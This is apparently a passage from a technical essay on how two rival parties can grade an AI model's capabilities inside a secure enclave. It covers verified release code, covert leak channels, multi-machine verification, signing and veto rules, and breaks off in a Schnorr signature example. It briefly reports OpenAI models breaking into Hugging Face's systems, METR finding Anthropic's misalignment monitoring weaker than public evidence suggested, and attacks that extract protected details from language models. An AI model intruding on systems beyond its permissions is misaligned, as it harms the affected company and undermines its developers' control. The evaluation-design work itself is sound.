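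### One way out

The software that handles the secrets has three parts. A's code runs the model, which takes a text question and returns a text answer. A marking program checks each answer against B's marking rules, counts the passes and writes the total into one fixed place in memory, called the slot. The release code reads the slot and sends the result.

The model and the marking program each run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops a program from opening a network connection, writing to a disk or reading another program's memory. If A hid code in its model to copy B's questions, that code could put the copy only in the model's answers, which the marking program reduces to a number.

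The sandbox's security depends on the operating system around it. Trask and colleagues point out that an administrator who can log in remotely could change the code after the enclave has reported its measurement. They therefore want the operating system's remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and its applications restricted to sending out little or nothing.

*A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* (Sinha, Costa and colleagues, 2016) bases a method of proof on the same arrangement. An application can communicate only through a small library with a narrow interface. People verify the library once, with a lot of effort, and an automatic tool checks that the application cannot bypass it. This suits A and B because A may bring a new model every month while the release code stays the same.

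### Checking code that stays secret

A sandbox lets each party accept code it has not read, but one flaw in the sandbox could expose everything. Each party would therefore also like to read the other's code, some of which is a trade secret. OpenMined's PySyft software, which managed the approvals in the 2026 pilots, lets the code's owner black out sensitive passages as long as those passages call only functions on an agreed list.

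Trask and colleagues explain that every program consists of smaller functions, which consist of still smaller ones, down to operations too basic to be secret. The code for a model may consist entirely of calls to an open-source library such as PyTorch, which adds and multiplies large arrays of numbers. Competitors would like to know which operations the model uses and in what order, but the operations themselves, such as adding two arrays, are common knowledge.

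A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden passages of the code against a list of allowed functions. The list leaves out any function that can reach the network or write data where another program could send it. For example, hidden code may add two arrays but may not start a web server. The other party receives the readable parts and an attestation that the hidden parts passed the check.

The check has to be strict, because a program in a flexible language such as Python can assemble a function's name while it runs. A tool that only searched the program's text for forbidden names would miss this.

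Even a perfect list controls only where data can go. A redacted marking program could still encode a secret in the grade using just additions and comparisons. A and B therefore allow redaction in the code that runs the model but not in the marking program. B's marking rules stay secret because they are data in B's file, but both sides can read the program that applies them.

### The release code

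The release code carries out the policy's rules on fields, grades, timing and failed runs:

```
 1  approval := the approval that both parties gave for this round
 2  if approval does not name this enclave's public key: shut down
 3  files_ok := both files match the commitments in approval
 4  slot := empty
 5  start the model and the marking program in their sandboxes
 6  wait until approval.release_time, then stop both
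 7  n := slot
 8  outcome := "no result"
 9  if files_ok and n is a whole number from 0 to 400:
10      if n < 100:       outcome := "0-24"
11      else if n < 200:  outcome := "25-49"
12      else if n < 300:  outcome := "50-74"
13      else:             outcome := "75-100"
14  send the six public fields, then outcome padded with spaces to 9 characters
15  erase everything and shut down
```

The program accepts only a number in the permitted range. If the marking program writes an out-of-range number such as 401, a sentence, or nothing, the outcome stays at "no result". The six public fields come from the approval, so the run cannot alter them.

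Lines 1 and 2 ensure that every run counts, even though the enclave keeps no tally. Each approval names one round and one public key, which the enclave generated when it started. If an operator restarts the enclave to try to get a second result, the enclave generates a new key and the old approval no longer works.

### A property of two runs

Write h for the public fields, f for whether the files matched, and n for the number in the slot. Let outcome(f, n) be the outcome that the policy prescribes, and out(h, f, n) the bytes that the program sends. A and B want to prove that

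if outcome(f, n) = outcome(f′, n′), then out(h, f, n) = out(h, f′, n′), for every h.

This is the delimited-release condition from the policy, applied to every byte that one program sends.

The formula starts after the commitment check, and the proof treats the check's result as an input, because only one model file can feasibly match a given commitment. If the theorem took the whole file as its secret, any other file would fail the check and lead to "no result", leaving almost no pairs of models with the same grade to compare.

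Proofs of this kind differ from most proofs about software because no single run can break the rule. Suppose a program stores the outcome in nine characters of memory that earlier held the exact score. It writes "50-74" over the first five and sends all nine. Someone who reads one message sees a correct grade followed by four odd characters. Only a comparison of two runs, such as one with 201 passes and one with 299, shows that those characters depend on the score.

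One way to prove such a property is to join two copies of the program into one, with separate variables, n₁ and n₂. The prover must then show that if the two prescribed outcomes are equal, the two messages are equal at the end. Ordinary proof tools can handle this because the result is a single program. The proof is laborious for long programs, since the tool has to keep track of everything the first copy did while it analyses the second.

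The other method follows both runs together and shows, after each step, that everything an observer could see still matches. In the release code, the two runs are identical up to line 6. At line 7 they may read different numbers, which is allowed because nobody outside can see n. They may then take different paths, since one run can end in "no result" because a file didn't match and the other because the slot was empty. But because the outcomes are assumed to be equal, both runs hold the same text at line 14 and send the same bytes from there.

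A program that always sent "no result" would also pass, so A and B need an ordinary proof that the grade is correct. For a program this short, that proof can also establish the two-run property, because a message that is always exactly the one the policy prescribes depends only on the public fields and the outcome. Comparing runs becomes necessary for larger software, such as an operating system, when nobody can write down exactly what it should output.

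Neither proof covers how the number got into the slot, so A and B also have to prove that n is the number of answers that pass B's rules.

### Earlier proofs about protected software

Researchers had proved properties of whole systems like this before anyone used enclaves to test AI. *Ironclad Apps* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2014) describes a complete set of verified software, with a kernel, drivers, cryptographic libraries and four applications. A remote user could send data to a machine and know that every instruction the machine executed followed the application's specification. One of the applications answered statistical queries about private data and added noise to its answers, which is close to what a release program does.

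Intel then brought out SGX, its first enclave technology, which protected a program from the operating system but not from bugs in the program itself. In *Moat*, Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues (2015) presented a tool that examines an enclave program's machine code and tries to prove that the program does not leak secrets to a hostile operating system. They tested it on small applications, including a one-time-password scheme.

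Intel had put the management of SGX enclaves into the processor, where outsiders could not inspect it. In *Komodo*, Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) moved this work into a small privileged program, the monitor, which they wrote in assembly code and proved correct. The hardware only has to provide protected memory, a source of random numbers and a few other basics.

The main theorem of Ferraiuolo and colleagues compares pairs of runs in which the attacker controls the operating system and one malicious enclave. Two machine states look the same to this attacker if they agree on the ordinary memory, the processor registers the attacker can read, and the malicious enclave's own memory. They prove that if two states look the same before a call to the monitor, they still look the same afterwards, and therefore after any number of calls in a row. Enclave programs can behave unpredictably,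 so the proof represents their choices by an unknown number and uses the same number in both runs.

A useful enclave has to return something, so it can't satisfy this completely. Komodo's proofs therefore make four exceptions, each valid only at a particular moment. For example, the operating system may learn the value an enclave leaves in a register when it exits, but not what that register contained when an interrupt stopped the enclave partway through.

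Ferraiuolo and colleagues did not try to prove that enclaves use the system sensibly, so their theorem would still hold if an enclave returned its secret as its exit value. A and B need a proof that the enclave is isolated, as in Komodo, and another about what the enclave's code releases.

Komodo was also much simpler than an AI server. The monitor and its enclaves ran on a single processor core. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer that lacked the memory isolation needed to stop a malicious operating system. Extending the first version to let enclaves request memory while running took six person-months, including the new proofs.

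### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to take too much labor to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with a project in which the company and its partner Theorem had the AI model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

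Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries, while a proof can cover every possible input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs, which began with fuzz tests, rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions in 239 of them for every input under 64 megabytes.

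The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

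Nobody has to read these proofs, because a program called Rocq checks every step. This helps parties who distrust each other. B could have an AI write the release code and its proof, and A could check the proof on its own computer without trusting B or the AI. Both would still have to read the statement being proved, because a valid proof can establish the wrong property.

The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the new work proves. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the library proofs show only that a program does not crash. A program proved not to crash could still print all 400 of B's questions. The library proofs also cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V, an open processor design, and they use a mathematical model in place of Linux. The enclaves in the 2024 and 2026 pilots used AMD and Intel processors, so A and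 B could not simply reuse the proofs.

But in at least one case Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, it showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard. The release code is trivial by comparison, and a marking program for pass/fail questions should be feasible. The sandbox and the operating system are bigger jobs, but no longer obviously out of reach for two governments that want the result. The software that drives the AI chips is harder still, which is a good reason to keep it inside a sandbox, so that as little as possible has to be proved about it.

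### From the proof to the running program

A proof about source code protects nobody if the enclave runs something else. To connect the two, each party takes the following steps on its own computers:

1. It checks the proof against the source code.
2. It compiles the source with the agreed version of the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.
3. It compares the measurement of the compiled software with the one in the enclave's attestation.

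This works only if the build is reproducible. The attestation must also cover more than the release code, because a corrupt operating system could read the slot directly. Trask and colleagues describe a chain in which each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.

The compiler is the weak point because a compromised one could insert a leak while translating a flawless source file. If both parties used the same compromised compiler, they would get the same faulty program with the same measurement, so comparing their builds would not reveal the leak.

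Formally verifying the machine code instead of the source closes this gap. Moat did this, as did Anthropic and Theorem, and the 2016 follow-up to Moat was designed so that nobody has to trust the compiler. The release code is also short enough for engineers on both sides to read its machine instructions.

A and B will always have to trust some components without proof. Ferraiuolo and colleagues list the ones they assumed were correct: the processor, the proof tools, the assembler and linker that produced the final program, and the bootloader that started it. A and B can reduce the risk by checking the proof with two independently written checkers, but they cannot prove anything about the processor using software that runs on it.

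### Channels outside the proof

The two-run theorem covers the bytes that the release code sends. It doesn't cover when they arrive, what happens if the program never sends them, or what a signature adds to them. A party that controls some of the enclave's code could use any of these to send hidden bits. (Attacks on the hardware itself are a separate matter.)

The policy fixes the release at noon, but small variations in the actual sending time can leak information. If a program can vary its delay within one second and an observer can time the message to the millisecond, the delay can carry almost ten bits, four times as much as the outcome. The model could cause this delay without touching the release code, for instance by keeping the processor busy. The fix is to stop the model and the marking program well before noon and pass the message to a simple relay that contains no secrets. The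 relay then sends the message at noon.

**Length.** Line 14 pads every outcome to nine characters so that all five messages have the same length. Response time can also reveal the length of an answer, because a language model takes longer to write a longer one. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) addresses this by having the model generate the same amount of text every time, with padding after the real answer.

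When a program in a Komodo enclave fails, the operating system receives only the type of failure. Even that would reveal too much for A and B, because each type would be another possible outcome. The release code therefore reports every failure as "no result". It must also keep running if the model crashes, so A and B run it separately from the model, with its own memory and timer. Otherwise, a crash could produce no output at all, which would be a sixth outcome and raise the year's maximum leak from 27.9 to 31 bits, above the agreed limit of 28.

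Many common signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. A dishonest program can use this to hide eight bits in a signature by signing the same message repeatedly until the signature's first byte matches those bits. This takes about 256 attempts and a fraction of a second. Each resulting signature is valid and looks random, but over 12 rounds the signatures can carry 96 bits.

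One way to keep the program from hiding confidential data in its signatures is to use a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, such as RSA with fixed padding. Other schemes compute the number that would otherwise be random from the message and the private key, but an outsider cannot tell whether the program followed that rule, so the proof has to cover the signing code. Encryption often uses random values too and needs the same care.

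The enclave's software can also hide data in the attestation report, which on both Intel's and AMD's enclaves has a 64-byte (512-bit) field that the software can fill as it likes. A and B can ask for the report before they send any secrets and require the field to contain a hash of the enclave's public key. The enclave can then sign the result with the matching private key, without needing a second report.

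### A language model at the exit

The release code can be this simple because A and B want only a grade. If they wanted written findings, something would have to judge whether the text reveals a secret, and a language model is the obvious candidate.

Duddu and He built such a system for several kinds of task, including answering one party's questions about another party's private document. They trained the answering model to resist attempts to extract protected details. A second model then checks each answer for leaks, and if it finds one, a third rewrites the answer to remove the leak.

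The experiments tested three answering models on three tasks. Without any defences, the models repeated protected details word for word in 49 to 100 per cent of deliberate attacks. With all the defences in place, 0 to 5 per cent of answers leaked something, whether the question was innocent or hostile. Training alone was unreliable. In one case it raised the leak rate for indirect questions, which ask a model to describe a secret or spell it out, from 61 to 89 per cent. Adding the checking models reduced that rate to 5 per cent.

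This is impressive for models of modest size, but it does not give the same kind of assurance as a proof. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 12 attempts would succeed at least once 46 per cent of the time. The true rate may also be higher than the measured one, because Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to catch paraphrased leaks and to count the ones that got through. A paraphrase that it failed to catch could therefore also be missed in the count. The data owners also had to mark the sensitive details in advance.

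A fixed filter does not interpret its input, so nobody can get an exception through persuasion. It also takes almost no time, while the checking model needed 8.6 seconds per answer and the rewriting model another 29.4. However, it can release only what its designers anticipated.

A language model and a fixed filter can also be used in sequence, with the filter reducing the model's judgement to one of a few permitted values. If B's questions had open-ended answers, A and B could use a language model as the marking program and apply such a filter to its judgement.

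### Separate machines that must agree

Everything so far assumes that both parties trust the same processor. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya thinks rival states will never do so. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any components, by changing how it treats the silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible to detect, even under an electron microscope.

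Cankaya therefore proposes that each side bring a machine that it trusts itself. The design is for checking what a country's AI data centres are doing, so one party, the prover, owns the secrets and the other, the verifier, wants an answer about them. It would work like this:

1. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer, with hardware and software from different sources. All three stand in the prover's data centre, under guard and cut off from outside networks.
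2. Optical splitters copy every input to all three machines.
3. Each machine works out the answer on its own.
4. The machines compare answers, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
5. The answer goes out over a line that another splitter copies to both parties, so each sees exactly what the other receives.

The only parts both sides have to trust are those that direct the light. A basic splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

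The verifier's machine handles the prover's secrets, so the prover needs to be sure that the machine's optical output carries no hidden signal in its timing or colour. The prover's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at a different time. The verifier might suspect this equipment of altering the answer, so a splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's machine for comparison.

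With this arrangement, a backdoor in one machine can spoil a result, but an attacker would have to corrupt all three machines in the same way to release a false one. A and B could apply this principle to their release code by each writing a version from the same policy. A mistake in one version would then show up as a disagreement between the two.

The machines must also produce identical results, which AI software does not do automatically. Computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips use different orders. This can change a word in a response, which can then change the grade for a question. Most changed words would not affect a grade, but one machine might count 299 passes and another 300. Cankaya solves this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how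 the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the model processed at once. Another machine can then repeat the arithmetic in the same order.

A larger difficulty is that A and B both have secrets. Cankaya's design puts the machines on the prover's premises and guards far more against leaks to the verifier than against leaks to the prover. If A hosted the machines, B's 400 questions would be on A's computer, in A's building. A and B would need a neutral site, or guards from both sides and shielding that works equally well against both. The system is also still a proposal, and Cankaya published the draft partly to find its flaws. A and B stay with the enclave for now, but they can adopt the split output line, which is cheap and lets each confirm that the other received the same bytes.

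Requiring the two machines to agree creates a small leak. B's machine could read A's weights and deliberately give a wrong answer whenever a certain bit is 1. The machines would then disagree, no result would be released, and B would learn from the missing result that the bit is 1. Cankaya counts one bit for each such event and suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before they become suspicious.

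With 12 rounds a year and no limit on faults, the pattern of faults could carry 12 bits. If the parties tolerate one fault a year, B's machine can spoil any one round or none, which makes 13 possibilities, or 3.7 bits. Tolerating two faults gives 79 possibilities, or 6.3 bits. If honest machines disagree by accident in 2 per cent of rounds, they will exceed a limit of one fault in about one year in 40.

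Investigators then have to establish whether the cause was sabotage or a technical fault. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn how it normally fails, and agreeing on a procedure in which the parties disclose more at each stage until they can identify the cause. The draft does not specify the stages.

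## What the parties sign, and when they approve it

The release code releases a grade even if A or B dislikes it, but outsiders will treat it as a joint result only if both sign it. Each side's power to suppress a result by withholding its signature depends on whether it signs before or after it learns the grade.

### Three approvals

"Approval" can refer to three acts. A and B approve the policy and the code once, and that approval lasts until they change either. They approve each run before particular files go into a particular enclave. They approve publication when they sign the resulting grade. If the agreement requires only that "both parties approve", A could sign the policy in January, approve a run in March, and then argue that it never agreed to publish that run's grade.

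In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one approval covers the policy, the run and publication, because the result is released automatically once both parties have approved the code. That is enough for a single test, but A and B will use the same code on many models, so they need a separate document for each approval. The policy approval covers the text of the policy and the enclave's measurement. The run approval specifies the files, the round, the release time and the enclave's public key. The parties approve publication by signing the result statement, a fixed string of bytes that contains the grade and identifies the model, the questions and the software.

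### Signing before or after the grade is known

The parties can give their final approval at three different times:

| When they sign | Who can suppress bad news | What a refusal reveals | Protection against a faulty run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for all rounds | Nobody can by refusing to sign, though A can fail to deliver a model | Nothing, because there is no later signature to refuse | Automatic checks |
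| Before each run | Either party, acting on a guess about the grade | That the party expected a bad grade or found a fault in the set-up | Automatic checks, and a check of the enclave and the commitments before the start |
| After seeing the grade | Either party, knowing the grade | Probably the grade | All of these checks, and each party's opinion of whether the grade is plausible |

Signing once for the whole year makes it hard for a party to back out, but it also gives the parties less control over the runs. They sign before any enclave has started, so they cannot include its public key in their approval, and nothing stops an operator from running the same round twice.

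If the parties approve each run, they can check the attestation first and name the key. A can still avoid some unfavorable results by testing its model on its own questions about network attacks and refusing to start a round when the model does well, but it would be guessing how the model will do on B's questions. The party that hosts the enclave can also switch it off during a round, though it does not know the grade then either.

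Before the run, A and B each sign five complete result statements, one for each possible outcome, because the grade doesn't exist yet. They send the signatures encrypted to the enclave, which checks all ten and does not start the run if any is invalid. Without this check, A could supply an invalid signature for `75-100` and valid ones for the rest. At the release time, the release code sends the two signatures that match the outcome, and the enclave erases the other eight. (Some signature schemes can merge the two into one.) Because the parties sign before the run, the signatures cannot carry anything the software learned during it. However, anyone who broke into the enclave would find valid signatures for all five outcomes, though only for that round.

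If the parties see the grade before they sign, each can block the results it dislikes. A dislikes high grades because they bring restrictions, and B may dislike low ones because they lift restrictions. If A vetoed the top two grades and B vetoed the lowest, the public would only see `25-49`. The party that signs second also has an advantage, because it already holds the other's signature and can choose when to publish. Vetoing a grade also doesn't hide it from the other party. If A vetoes, B can still tell a journalist the grade, and can prove it if the enclave signed the preview.

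### How developers use a last look

Developers who share private information with outside evaluators can already affect the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The public can rarely tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

Developers have legitimate reasons for wanting this control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions.

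One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that covers the danger that the company's models might act against its intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the report's internal version to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made only minor changes and kept all their conclusions.

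In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic behaved well here, but the case is weak evidence about vetoes in general. Reviews that developers veto aren't published, so the published ones are a biased sample.

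On 5 November, METR published two more reviews under different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) included a finding that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, that its models had plausibly crossed one of its own early-warning thresholds.

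METR's conclusions became public in all three cases, but in one of them most of the best evidence did not. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. If evaluators publish only a verdict, few people can tell whether they investigated well, and a company can more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

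A and B publish no evidence at all, so if either of them vetoed the grade, the public would have nothing left.

### Does a grade need a last look?

Reviewing a report before release protects secrets best when nobody can predict what the report will contain. METR's reviewers write long texts about private systems, and a developer may find a damaging detail in any paragraph. A and B's enclave can produce only five messages, so each party can read them all before the run and decide whether it could accept each one being published. If A can't accept `75-100`, it should not sign the policy.

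The stronger argument for a veto is that it might catch a faulty run. Suppose A's model loads incorrectly and produces gibberish, so the enclave releases `0-24`. Someone at B who knows that public models pass half of the questions would be suspicious. But the grade doesn't show the cause, so they could only object that it looks wrong, and a party will be tempted to make the same objection to any grade it dislikes.

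Two automatic tests would catch many of these faults without giving anyone a choice. The enclave can run a public model on B's questions and check that the score falls within a range given in B's file. It can also test A's model on a few public prompts with known answers. If either test fails, the enclave releases "no result". Both tests finish before A's model receives any of B's questions, so their results cannot depend on the grade. A party could rig its own test to fail, but it would have to decide to do so before the run, when it could just as well refuse to start. A and B add both tests to the conditions in rule 9.

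### Limiting the veto

The parties could compromise by allowing a veto only on listed grounds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for redactions to evaluators' reports. It cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and could indicate whether the redactions matter to its conclusions.

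Existing agreements are often looser. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

Listed grounds suit a long report better than a grade, because the parties can remove a paragraph from a report and keep its conclusion, but they can't redact part of a grade such as `50-74`. "Commercially sensitive" would also cover almost any high grade, because a high grade can keep A's product off the market. A and B would need a judge they both trust to decide whether each objection was genuine, and they don't have one.

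Another compromise is to allow the veto but record its use. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that lets a developer block the findings while the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. They note that the clause could encourage developers to take part but would let them withhold adverse findings from the public. People might also assume that a review had a good result just because it took place.

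With only a few possible grades, people can often guess what a recorded veto hides. Suppose that A's models would earn one of the top two grades in 30 per cent of rounds and that A always vetoes those grades. Suppose also that A has an honest reason for a veto in 5 per cent of the other rounds. When outsiders see a veto, the probability that it hides one of the top two grades is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90.

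If honest reasons for a veto came up in half of the other rounds, the probability would be only 46 per cent. A recorded veto therefore conceals a bad grade only if honest vetoes are common, so a party that wants to hide bad grades has a motive to make honest vetoes common.

A trusted reader can reduce this uncertainty by looking at the withheld material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR (2026) received a version of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, that included five passages missing from the public version. This method depends on readers trusting METR, and A and B have no equivalent.

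They therefore keep to rule 3, which allows no veto once a round has started. Either side can still refuse to start, so they add a rule that makes refusals visible:

14. **Refusing a round.** Either party may propose a round. If the other does not approve it within seven days, the public record names the party that refused. A refusal is justified only if the enclave's attestation does not match the approved measurement, a field breaks this policy, or the round would exceed a leakage budget. The refusing party must publish the evidence.

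All three grounds concern facts that anyone can check, and none depends on the grade. The record is complete only if the parties publicly register each proposed round before it starts.

### The result statement

The result statement has ten fields:

| Field | Bytes | Content | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | 8 | `RESULT` and two spaces | Someone presents a run approval as a published grade |
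| Policy | 32 | Hash of the policy's text | Someone interprets the grade under other rules, such as different cuts |
| Software | 48 | The enclave's measurement | Someone passes off a grade from altered marking code |
| Model | 32 | A's commitment | A applies the grade to a different model |
| Questions | 32 | B's commitment | B claims that the grade came from a different test |
| Round | 6 | Year and number, such as `202703` | A party hides a round, which would leave a gap in the numbers |
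| Random value | 32 | Hash of two random numbers, one from each party | Someone reuses signatures from an abandoned attempt at the same round |
| Release time | 20 | `2027-03-08T12:00:00Z` | Someone presents an old grade as new |
| Expiry | 20 | `2027-06-06T12:00:00Z` | Someone relies on the grade after circumstances have changed |
| Outcome | 9 | One of the five permitted values, padded with spaces | Someone adds detail, such as "nearly 75" |

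This list replaces the fields in rule 4. It uses a hash of the policy because two different texts could both be labeled "version 1". Of these fields, only the outcome depends on the run, so the proof about the release code still holds with the extra fields.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a similar certificate for confidential datasets, models and software. It contains hashes of the code, inputs and outputs. The enclave signs it with a key tied to its attestation, so anyone can check the certificate after the enclave no longer exists. A and B's enclave signs the result statement in the same way, and the parties also sign it themselves.

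Akkus and Rimac's certificate has no round number or expiry date, and its time and random value are optional. A buyer who wants to know what a dataset contains may not need any of these, but A and B need all four because they test repeatedly. The certificate also records the computation's energy use, which ranged from 1.7 to 198 watt-hours in the published examples. A and B must leave this out because energy use, like running time, could reveal the model's size or the length of its answers.

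A grade needs an expiry date even if the model file and the questions stay the same, because people may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities or give it new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings include the assumptions behind them and lapse when those assumptions fail. A fixed date is cruder, but the parties don't have to agree on whether an assumption has failed.

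A and B have to be careful about what happens on that date. If restrictions lapsed together with the grade, A could escape them by refusing further tests. If an expired grade always led to tighter restrictions, B could impose them by refusing further tests. They settle on this rule:

15. **Expiry.** A grade expires 90 days after release. If no new grade has replaced it by then, the restrictions for the next grade up apply until one does. If Party B refused a round without justification during those 90 days, the existing restrictions continue instead. Restrictions for the top grade never lapse through expiry.

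### Encoding the same bytes

Both parties must sign exactly the same bytes, because a signature for one string of bytes fails for any other. A's software might write the third grade with a hyphen and B's with an en dash. The two versions look almost identical on a screen, but in UTF-8 the grade takes five bytes with the hyphen and seven with the en dash. Two programs could also write the same release time differently, since noon in London in winter is 13:00 in Paris.

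Fields that run together cause a more dangerous problem, because one signature could then cover two different statements. If round numbers had no fixed length, for example, the digits `2027112` could mean round 1 followed by a field beginning with 12, or round 11 followed by a field beginning with 2. A and B avoid this by giving every field a fixed position and length, for a total of 239 bytes. They also allow only one alphabet, one time zone and one spelling of each outcome.

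Each side writes its own program to produce the statement. During a rehearsal, the parties compare the programs' outputs for all five outcomes and for awkward cases such as the last round of a year. If a mismatch remains, the enclave will find invalid signatures before the real run and will not start. If the parties signed after seeing the grade instead, the same mistake would look like a veto.

### Who may sign, and where they keep the keys

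A valid signature proves only that someone used a private key. The policy must therefore list each public key, the office that controls it and the kind of document it may sign. Otherwise, a government could disown an unwelcome grade by claiming that a junior official had no authority to approve the round.

The policy commits a state for years, so a minister or someone with formal authority from the government should sign it. In a company, the board or the chief executive should make this decision. Approving a round is a monthly technical decision that the head of an agency or a company's head of security can make. A should not let an executive approve rounds if their product launch depends on the grade.

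Signing before the run also protects the signers from pressure. If an official has to approve `75-100` after seeing it, a superior may call to influence the decision. This is harder to do when the official signs all five possible outcomes a week earlier, because nobody yet knows which one the enclave will release.

Each party should keep its private keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that produce signatures without revealing the key. A thief can copy a key from an ordinary computer and use it for years, but can obtain signatures from a module only while he has access to it. Each party needs a second module in another building, because a failure of its only module would look to outsiders like a refusal to sign.

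Modules can also require several people to unlock them. The organisation that manages the root key of the internet's domain-name system needs at least three of seven outside volunteers before its module will sign, and it streams the ceremony on video. For a monthly approval, requiring any two of three officials would be more practical. If each official is independently unavailable 5 per cent of the time, requiring two particular people will delay about one round in ten, while requiring any two of three will delay about one in 140. Under either rule, a dishonest official needs an accomplice to unlock the module.

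Requiring two people to sign helps little if both rely on the same compromised screen. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed the transaction, so the signers approved a different transaction from the one they saw. To guard against this, A's and B's officials can each build the 239-byte statements on a separate computer and check, before signing, that the hashes match those on the module's own display.

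## Signature schemes that need both parties

The simplest way for A and B to show that both approved a result is for each to attach an ordinary signature. An outsider checks each signature with its signer's public key and accepts the result only if both are valid. In other schemes, several parties together produce one signature that anyone can check with one public key. These schemes help when many parties sign or space is scarce, but A and B gain much less from them.

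### Two signatures side by side

A and B can sign separately without exchanging messages. Each can choose its own algorithm, use its own hardware modules and replace its own key. If one signature is invalid, everyone can see whose it is.

Merging the two signatures into one would save A and B only 768 bytes a year with Ed25519, a widely used scheme whose signatures take 64 bytes each. The saving matters more in Bitcoin, because thousands of computers store every transaction.

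A more useful advantage of a merged signature is that checking it automatically enforces the rule that both parties must sign. A badly written program that checks separate signatures might accept a result that only A has signed, whereas half a signature under a joint key fails the check like any other invalid signature. A and B can get most of this protection with separate signatures by publishing a checking program and test files that include a result with one signature missing.

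### Multi-signatures and threshold signatures

A multi-signature scheme requires every named party to sign, while a threshold scheme requires signatures from any t members of a group of n, for example any two of three. When the group has two members and both must sign, the two schemes give the same guarantee.

These schemes differ in what an outsider can learn about the signers. MuSig2 is a multi-signature scheme designed with Bitcoin in mind, and according to its specification, *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures*, someone watching the blockchain cannot distinguish its joint keys from a single signer's. But anyone who has A's and B's separate public keys can recompute the joint key and confirm that signing required both parties. A threshold signature doesn't show which members signed. If A, B and a neutral body shared a two-of-three key, a result that B had refused to sign would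 look the same as one that B had accepted.

### A joint signature in small numbers

MuSig2 builds on a scheme by the German cryptographer Claus Schnorr. A small example can show how two parties share it. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

After 11 steps the list repeats, so only the exponent's value modulo 11 matters. Calculating a power from its exponent is easy. In a large enough group, nobody knows a feasible way to recover the exponent from the power, and the scheme's security depends on this.

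1. **Keys.** A's secret key is 3, so its public key is 2³ = 8. B's secret key is 5, so its public key is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The joint public key is 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves 3. It matches the secret key 3 + 5 = 8, which neither party has.
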